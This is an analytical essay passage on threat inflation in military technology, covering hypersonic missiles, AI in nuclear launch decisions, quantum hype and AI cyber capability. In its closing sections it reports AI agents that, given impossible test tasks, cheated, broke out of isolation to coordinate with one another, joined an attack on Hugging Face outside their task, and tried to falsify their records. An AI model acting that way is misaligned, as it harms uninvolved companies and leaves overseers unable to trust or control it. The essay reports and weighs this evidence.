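They also admit that the HTV-2 was not an especially good glider. Its designers had hoped for a lift-to-drag ratio of 3.5 to 4. By the 2023 formula, a glider with a ratio of 4 would cover about 8,800 km while slowing from 6 to 3 km/s, instead of 5,700 km. Tracy and Wright think the heat may rule out much higher ratios, but they leave the question open.

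The 2020 model has less to say about shorter-range gliders, which the United States had come to prefer. The follow-up takes these on, covering ranges up to a few thousand kilometres and speeds of Mach 5 to 12, or 5 to 12 times the speed of sound. It asks whether existing defences could stop them. The most relevant defence is Patriot, an American system that intercepts missiles as they dive at a target:

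- To hit a dodging target reliably, an interceptor must be able to accelerate sideways two to three times as hard as the target can.
- That ability grows with the square of speed. For the vehicles in the study, this means the interceptor must be about as fast as the target.
- Wright and Tracy estimate that the best Patriot interceptor flies at about Mach 6, so a glider must stay above Mach 6 for most of its dive to escape.
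- To do that, it must begin the dive at about Mach 10. If it has glided 1,000 km first, it must have begun the glide at about Mach 13, which takes a much heavier rocket.

A sufficiently fast glider could get past the best Patriot, so the claim that nothing can stop these weapons is partly true. But a ballistic missile with a warhead that can manoeuvre as it falls could do the same, often more cheaply. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that gliders could cost a third more. An aircraft limited to 3,000 kg per weapon could launch a glider fast enough to get past the Patriot from about 400 km away, and the ballistic missile from about 1,000 km. Gliders have the longer range when they don't have to outrun a defence. A slower glider weighing about 5,000 kg could reach 3,000 km, compared with 2,000 km for a ballistic missile of the same weight.

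Turning in mid-flight is also less useful than it sounds. A glider at Mach 10 that turns 30 degrees and then turns back shifts its path sideways by only about 100 km and cuts its total glide from 985 km to 565 km.

People who want these weapons usually make a different comparison. Second Line of Defense's *The Coming of Hypersonic Weapons to the U.S. Operational Force* (2025) credits them with significant advantages in speed, range and precision. Defense.info's *The United States Prepares to Deploy Hypersonic Weapons* calls for early deployment alongside new bombers, so that the United States could disrupt an enemy's opening moves. The existing alternative for that job is often an aircraft or a slow cruise missile, and a hypersonic missile is certainly faster than either.

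America's long-range ballistic missiles carry only nuclear warheads, so an enemy might mistake one with a conventional warhead for the start of a nuclear war. The United States became interested in gliders after 2001 partly to reduce that risk. However, the peace organisation Project Ploughshares points out that many hypersonic weapons can carry either kind of warhead, so an enemy could still mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one.

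### The record in Ukraine

In 2020, General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, told the Senate, "There is no defense against hypersonic." Russia has since attacked Ukraine with two types of missile that already had a reputation as hypersonic weapons. The Kinzhal is an air-launched version of the Iskander-M ballistic missile, and the Tsirkon is a cruise missile.

Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (2026) describes how Russia's Kinzhal and Tsirkon missiles have performed in Ukraine. Russia first fired Kinzhals in March 2022, at supply depots that older missiles could have hit. In May 2023, Ukraine shot one down with a Patriot, and twelve days later it stopped a volley of six. It used a version of the interceptor that dates from the late 1990s. Since then, it has reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts against Kinzhals. By the end of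 2024, it had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third of the Tsirkons Russia had used. Both figures are rough because they come from a single news article of November 2024.

The interception figures refute Milley. Tracy notes that the rate for Kinzhals is no worse than the rate one critical analysis gives for Patriot against Iraq's primitive Scuds in 1991. This is a good reason to doubt that hypersonic missiles are uniquely hard to stop, but most of the missiles still got through, so it is little reason to feel safe from them.

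A weapon much cruder than a hypersonic missile surprised Ukraine's allies most. Russia fitted old unguided bombs with folding wings and satellite guidance so that aircraft could release them about 70 km from their targets. When these glide bombs appeared in early 2023, observers took them as a sign that Russia was running out of better weapons. Ukraine has had little success stopping them, and analysts say they have helped Russia advance. Russia ordered more than 70,000 of the kits for 2025.

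Tracy argues that new weapons usually come to be seen as normal once someone has used them, and that experts then correct their opinion of those they had overrated or underrated. His evidence is these cases and Russia's first use, in 2024, of the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that President Putin also called hypersonic. He allows for exceptions, above all nuclear weapons.

The pattern fits Tracy's cases, but they all come from one country in one war, and much of his evidence is statements by Western officials. If the Pentagon had a reason to promote hypersonic missiles when it wanted money for them, Ukraine's allies also had a reason to play down the Kinzhal once Russia was firing it. Tracy is more willing to see self-interest in the Pentagon's claims than in the allies'.

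Interception has since become much rarer. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to late November 2026. An outside research group estimated that Russia had launched 331. Results vary widely between attacks. Euronews' *Air force* (2026) reported in early July that Ukraine had failed to intercept any ballistic missiles. Militarnyi's *Zelensky* (2026) gives the president's figure of a 60 percent interception rate for one attack on Kyiv in September.

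This collapse mostly reflects a shortage of interceptors. The 8 percent is a share of all launches, including missiles that nobody tried to shoot down, so it can't be compared with the earlier figure of a quarter of attempts. President Zelensky said that Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month. At that rate, it would have received 36 over three months, enough to stop at most 11 percent of the missiles, leaving aside older stocks. The Associated Press's *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) describes the same problem for ordinary ballistic missiles and adds that the war with Iran has used up large numbers of interceptors. Ukraine's cities are badly exposed, but the figures do not separate hypersonic missiles from the rest, so they can't show that hypersonic speed caused the collapse.

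None of this directly tests the 2020 model, which describes a glider that starts gliding at about Mach 20 and travels between continents. The Tsirkon has an engine, and the Kinzhal's range after launch is probably about 500 km. Experts disagree about whether the Kinzhal is a glider. Wright and Tracy classed it in 2023 as a ballistic missile that manoeuvres as it comes down, but Tracy called it a glider in a 2026 article and said the line between the two is ambiguous. The war also provides little evidence about intercontinental flight times or what satellites can see. It is more relevant to the follow-up, because a Ukrainian air force spokesman gave the same explanation for why the Tsirkon is vulnerable: it slows down as it dives through thick air.

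### Does speed force states to automate?

In *America Needs a Dead Hand*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States may need an AI system that detects a nuclear attack, chooses among responses the president has approved in advance, and orders the launch. They say new weapons are shrinking the time for a decision, perhaps to six minutes. Heuser (2025), in *Lessons from the Past, Horizons for the Future*, also thinks that shorter decision times push states towards automated retaliation, or towards striking first, though she regrets this more. She calculates that Avangard, Russia's long-range glider, could cover 2,500 km in ten minutes, hardly long enough to get a head of government on the phone.

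This convergence warning depends on two weak claims: that hypersonic missiles sharply cut the time available to respond, and that the lost time makes automation necessary.

Heuser exaggerates the change in flight time by writing that intercontinental missiles used to take a "few hours". Lowther and McGiffin put it at about 30 minutes, or 15 for a missile launched from a submarine. Heuser's ten-minute flight is short mainly because it covers only 2,500 km. Wright and Tracy calculate that a ballistic missile on a low path takes less time to travel 2,000 to 3,000 km than a comparable glider. If ten minutes is too little for a human decision, it was already too little during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system and the United States decided against one.

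As for the second step, a government needs to decide within minutes only if it plans to launch before the enemy's missiles land. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that in other situations leaders may have days or weeks to decide. A country whose submarines or mobile missiles would survive an attack can wait to find out what happened. Lowther and McGiffin list a stronger ability to strike back as an alternative to AI, but point out that it means accepting many American deaths in the first strike.

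The glider calculations don't rebut all of the warnings. Lowther and McGiffin also worry about stealthy cruise missiles, which are slow but hard to detect. Hudson Institute's *China and Russia's Hypersonic Weaponry Threatens US Early Warning System* argues that manoeuvring hypersonic vehicles are one part of a larger effort to defeat American early warning. If an attacker could also blind the satellites, radar might pick up a glider only in its last 500 km, which at 3 km/s leaves less than three minutes. The two technologies would then be more dangerous together than apart. But the attack on the satellites would have to succeed, and losing them would itself be a warning that something was wrong.

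Even then, a shortage of time is a much better argument for automating defence than for automating retaliation. A Patriot crew may have only seconds for the final engagement, so computers must handle much of it, and a mistake usually wastes an interceptor. An AI system that launches nuclear weapons by mistake could start a nuclear war. Faster computing also would not show whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

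## Why might warnings about new technologies be exaggerated, and where have skeptics been wrong?

The Pentagon's misleading comparisons about hypersonic missiles fit a pattern that scholars had already described. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) borrows a narrower definition of threat inflation from political science: an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". This definition is hard to apply because it requires an attempt, and an official who sincerely overestimates a danger isn't making one.

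The skeptics' model case is the argument for invading Iraq in 2003. Officials spoke of "weapons of mass destruction", a label that covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons are by far the most destructive, but Iraq was more likely to have the others. Using one label for all three let officials combine the horror of nuclear weapons with the plausibility of chemical ones. The New York Times, relying on anonymous officials, reported that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Cheney then cited the story on television as support, which made one source look like two. Technical experts at the Department of Energy had concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets.

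The label "emerging and disruptive technologies", which NATO applies to nine fields, also makes it easy to credit the least mature technologies with the progress of the most mature. It groups AI, which people use every day, with quantum computers, which do little useful work yet. It also includes hypersonic weapons, although hypersonic speed is not new. America's Minuteman III ballistic missile, in service since 1970, reaches 23 times the speed of sound.

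### Weapons announced for effect

The security researcher Dominika Kunertova is developing a theory of why states make inflated claims. The Belfer Center's *Busting Tech Hype*, which announces a seminar on her project, describes "press-released" weapons and "status-faking" instruments that may feed a technology-driven security spiral. In such a spiral, a government shows off a weapon to gain status or frighten rivals. The rivals cannot check how well it works, so they fund their own, and the first government takes their programmes as a reason to spend more.

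Kunertova (2023), in *Les nouvelles armes hypersoniques*, considered the effect of hypersonic missiles mainly psychological. China, for example, first released a launch video of its DF-17 missile just before the country's Army Day. Australia, France, India, Japan and others were exploring the technology, partly to avoid being surprised. The video's timing is weak evidence that the effect is mainly psychological, though, because a state with a working missile also has reasons to show it off.

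She still thought these weapons might matter to NATO at short range, and she wanted better defences and arms control. She also repeated an estimate that hypersonic cruise missiles would not be operational until the 2040s. If the Tsirkon counts as one, that estimate was far too late, because Russia was firing Tsirkons at Ukraine by 2024.

### Optimism and panic

Officials may also exaggerate because they believe what they are saying. Lin (2026) argues in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* that the US military overrates its own future weapons because of habits of thought, a "can-do" culture and competition for money between the armed services. People need less evidence to accept a claim when they want to believe it. In the 1980s, for example, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called a shield against nuclear missiles "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions" to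 any problem.

The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a gun that fires projectiles with electromagnetic force, then cancelled it in 2021. The barrel wore out quickly, and ships could not supply enough power. A former Air Force secretary suggested that a laser carried by a modified 747 might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The Pentagon mothballed the aircraft in 2011 because it would have had to circle inside enemy airspace to hit missiles just after launch.

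Lin writes about hope, but his explanation probably applies to some fears too. An official who expects lasers to transform war will worry about a rival's lasers for the same reason.

Lin also warns that skeptics can underestimate a technology. In 1977, government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its users had not formally shown that they needed it. Receivers still weighed eight kilograms in the Gulf War of 1991, but today nearly every American military vehicle, ship and aircraft depends on GPS. Lin cites Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. He also borrows a former deputy defence secretary's example that electricity mattered in war because it made radios, radar and guided weapons possible, not because it was used as a weapon itself.

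Many effects of technology convergence would be indirect in this way, so skeptics are most likely to be wrong when they apply a sound objection about the next five years to the next thirty. But Lin chose cases whose outcomes were already known, so they cannot be used to estimate how often either mistake occurs.

Adam Thierer puts more weight on public fear. In a post for the Technology Liberation Front (2012), a technology policy blog, he said his paper on "technopanics" extended Brito and Watkins's analysis. The paper, published in a law journal in 2013, warned against a precautionary rule for information technology, which would require people to show that something is safe before they may use it. He has since made similar arguments about AI. A history of false alarms is a good reason to start out doubtful about a new one, but not to stay doubtful once someone has measured what the technology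 can do. "Panic" also seems the wrong word for a warning from engineers who have just tested their own product.

### Quantum technology and space

Frank Smith published the main scholarly critique of quantum hype in national security, first as an article in 2020. In *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security*, Smith (2022) says hype can mean either exaggeration, which is false by definition, or talk that raises expectations and so attracts money and attention, whether or not the expectations come true. He prefers the second meaning and concludes that hype is common in national security and has real consequences. In a talk for the Cato Institute's *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security*, he left open whether quantum technology would deliver. Showing that a field is full of hype in Smith's sense therefore does not show that the warnings about it are wrong.

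The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US military's National Defense University, says quantum computing isn't ready for immediate military use. For the next five years, it is more concerned about surprises from quantum sensors in niche uses. After that, its main concern is how long it will take to replace today's encryption, which needs to happen before a quantum computer can break it. The US standards agency published the core replacement standards in August 2024.

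Skeptics can be right that a code-breaking machine is far off and still be wrong that there is time to wait, because an enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose replacing the encryption takes 8 years, and the last messages sent under the old system must stay secret for another 10. A machine that arrived in 15 years could expose those messages 3 years too soon.

Kop (2026) makes a convergence claim about the same dates, arguing that AI can speed up quantum engineering and so bring the threat nearer. This is plausible, but the size of the effect matters. With the invented figures above, replacement started today would already be too late even if AI did not speed up the machine's arrival. If the machine were 30 years away, AI would have to cut the wait by more than 12 years to make replacement too late.

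Claims about quantum communication have fared worse. Quantum key distribution shares encryption keys in a way that reveals eavesdropping. Another article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies cites a Pentagon advisory board's finding that China, despite heavy investment, had not made the technology capable or secure enough for military use.

The evidence on AI and space systems is thinner still. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that their convergence makes escalation harder to predict, but this depends on how governments would behave in a crisis, which no laboratory test can settle. The best-known recent combination of space with another weapon technology, China's 2021 launch of a hypersonic glider on a rocket that went into orbit, did not depend on AI. Kunertova points out that the Soviet Union had an orbital bombardment system from 1969 to 1983 and that the space shuttle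 was an orbiter that glided home. A new combination of old parts can still get around defences facing another direction, but China could already reach the United States with ordinary missiles.

### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm?

Defence agencies and their contractors can get larger budgets when people are alarmed. Brito and Watkins warned of a "cyber-industrial complex" that would both sell solutions and drum up demand for them. An AI company that calls its model dangerous is also advertising the model's power, and the company may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

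Skeptics have interests too. Several people who wrote the 2024 review of AI and biological risk worked for Cohere, which sells language models. The review's advice to improve tests before requiring them would have eased the burden on such companies. Tracy, the 2020 missile study's lead author, worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for arms control. Brito, Watkins and Thierer, who argued against regulating the internet, were all at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours light regulation.

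An example with invented numbers shows how much a motive should count. Suppose you think a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real. If an expert with nothing to gain would warn you 90 percent of the time when it is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't, that expert's warning should raise your estimate to 69 percent. If a contractor would warn you 90 percent of the time when it is real and 80 percent of the time when it isn't, the contractor's warning should raise your estimate only to 22 percent. The contractor's warning is very weak evidence of the danger, but it gives you no reason to lower your estimate below 20 percent.

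Someone's motives matter most when you have to take their word. Other physicists can rerun Tracy and Wright's simulation, so it hardly matters who employs its lead author. Claims that an official bases on secret intelligence deserve much more skepticism, because outsiders can't check them.

### Cyberattack as a test of skepticism

The debate over cyberattacks is old enough that we can judge how skeptics fared. In 2010, a US senator compared the potential effects of cyberattacks to those of weapons of mass destruction. A commission convened by a Washington think tank had already said that America was losing a hidden battle. Part of its evidence was that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins replied that probing a network is like trying a doorknob to see whether it's locked. Even an unskilled hacker can do it, and the number of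 attempts doesn't show that any succeeded. They accepted that criminals and hostile states posed real risks, but asked for evidence of catastrophe that the public could verify.

In a 2012 article called *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be potentially lethal, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose. He argued that no known cyberattack met all three conditions, and he classed those with political aims as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

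Soon after Brito and Watkins published their conclusion that the danger was overblown, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, on Princeton's CITP Blog, rejected it. But much better evidence about what software can do arrived only in 2026.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a British government test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The institute spent five months building the network with help from a security firm, and did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had to take control of the research division's Windows systems, starting without a password or instructions on how to do it.

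| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Several conditions made the task easier. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder, and one standard Windows defence was off because it clashed with the simulation. A router error also let the models pose as machines inside the network. Other conditions made the task harder. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models had no internet access, and a small network without real users or cloud services offers fewer ways in. The institute describes the result as a lower bound.

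In the test, both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. This refutes the idea that AI can only repeat known techniques along a route somebody has prepared. The test does not show that the public version of either model could rob a well-guarded company.

Progress was also faster than the AI Security Institute expected. In April, the institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on an easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes the institute's chief executive as saying that staff had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. However, the security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware,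 but none of the "Elite" ones.

A long chain of steps protected these networks less than multiplying the odds of each step might suggest. An attacker with one try at each of 32 independent steps, and a 90 percent chance of success at each, would finish only about 3 percent of the time. But an attacker on a computer can usually retry a failed step within minutes, at almost no cost, and learn something from the failure. Someone growing a virus may wait days to learn that a step has failed, and then need more materials. This is a good reason to expect skepticism to hold up better in biology than in hacking, though we can't tell from it how long skepticism will hold up.

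### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how it happened:

1. OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking test. Some of the tasks were impossible, because of a mistake in the test.
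2. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Through a shared store of software packages, they discovered other agents from which they were supposed to be isolated.
3. About 1,200 agents used a makeshift message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.
4. They soon worked out the answers, but wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them.
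5. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised this was outside their task.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but METR says the report discloses any other removal important to the conclusions.

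The Hugging Face break-in does not fit the threat models skeptics usually examine. Whole-chain analysis starts from a person's intention to do harm, but nobody wanted to attack the company, so an analyst would have found no attacker to assess.

### Which skeptical claims survive?

Ordinary cybercrime followed more slowly. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The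 skeptic's observation was accurate in September, but the rise may already have begun by then.

The centre added that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses. Skeptics who say that AI has produced no new kind of cyberattack can still point to what criminals actually do, but the laboratory result a week later makes it risky to predict that this will last. The larger change so far is that attacks have become faster and cheaper.

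Rid's argument about war still holds almost entirely. The tests and the Hugging Face break-in show what software can do, but neither was an act of war. A state that can break into a rival's networks must still decide that doing so is worth the risk of retaliation, and must turn access into political gain. Brito and Watkins's demand for verifiable evidence also remains sound, and the AI Security Institute has now met part of it by publishing its test conditions. Their 2011 article did not predict that software would never become this capable, which would have been wrong.

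### When "hype" is the wrong objection

Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, criticise the habit of dismissing claims about AI as hype. They take hype to mean a promise that a tool can do something it can't, so calling a claim hype addresses only whether the tool works. But a tool that works badly can still do harm. Face-recognition software that misidentifies people leads to false arrests, and a government that scans students' posts with unreliable software can frighten them into silence because nobody knows whom it will flag.

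Blix and Glimmer's criticism applies well to hypersonic missiles. If Kunertova is right, an unreliable missile can start an arms race as long as rivals believe it works, and proving that it is oversold will not undo what they have already built. The criticism applies less well to biological weapons, because a virus that fails to grow cannot infect anyone. Blix and Glimmer also mock the idea that language models plot and scheme. But whatever the models' inner lives, the agents in METR's investigation researched how to falsify their own records and sometimes succeeded.

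Overrating and underrating a technology are both harmful. Lin describes how Germany poured resources into the V-2 missile and other "wonder weapons" during the Second World War, rather than into conventional arms that would have served it better. Underrating a technology leaves people without protection when it arrives.

A doubtful warning can justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive one. A precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. A $10 million measure that would prevent a $1 billion loss is worthwhile at any probability above 1 percent. If the measure costs $500 million, the probability must exceed 50 percent.

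Governments deciding whether to act on a warning should consider how rivals will react. Around 1970, the United States began putting several warheads on each missile, partly to overcome Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union soon did the same, and its larger missiles could carry more of them. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis. Fixing old software flaws doesn't create that danger, so it is sensible even if the cyber forecasts are too pessimistic. Building a missile to match a rival's requires much better evidence that the rival's missile works.
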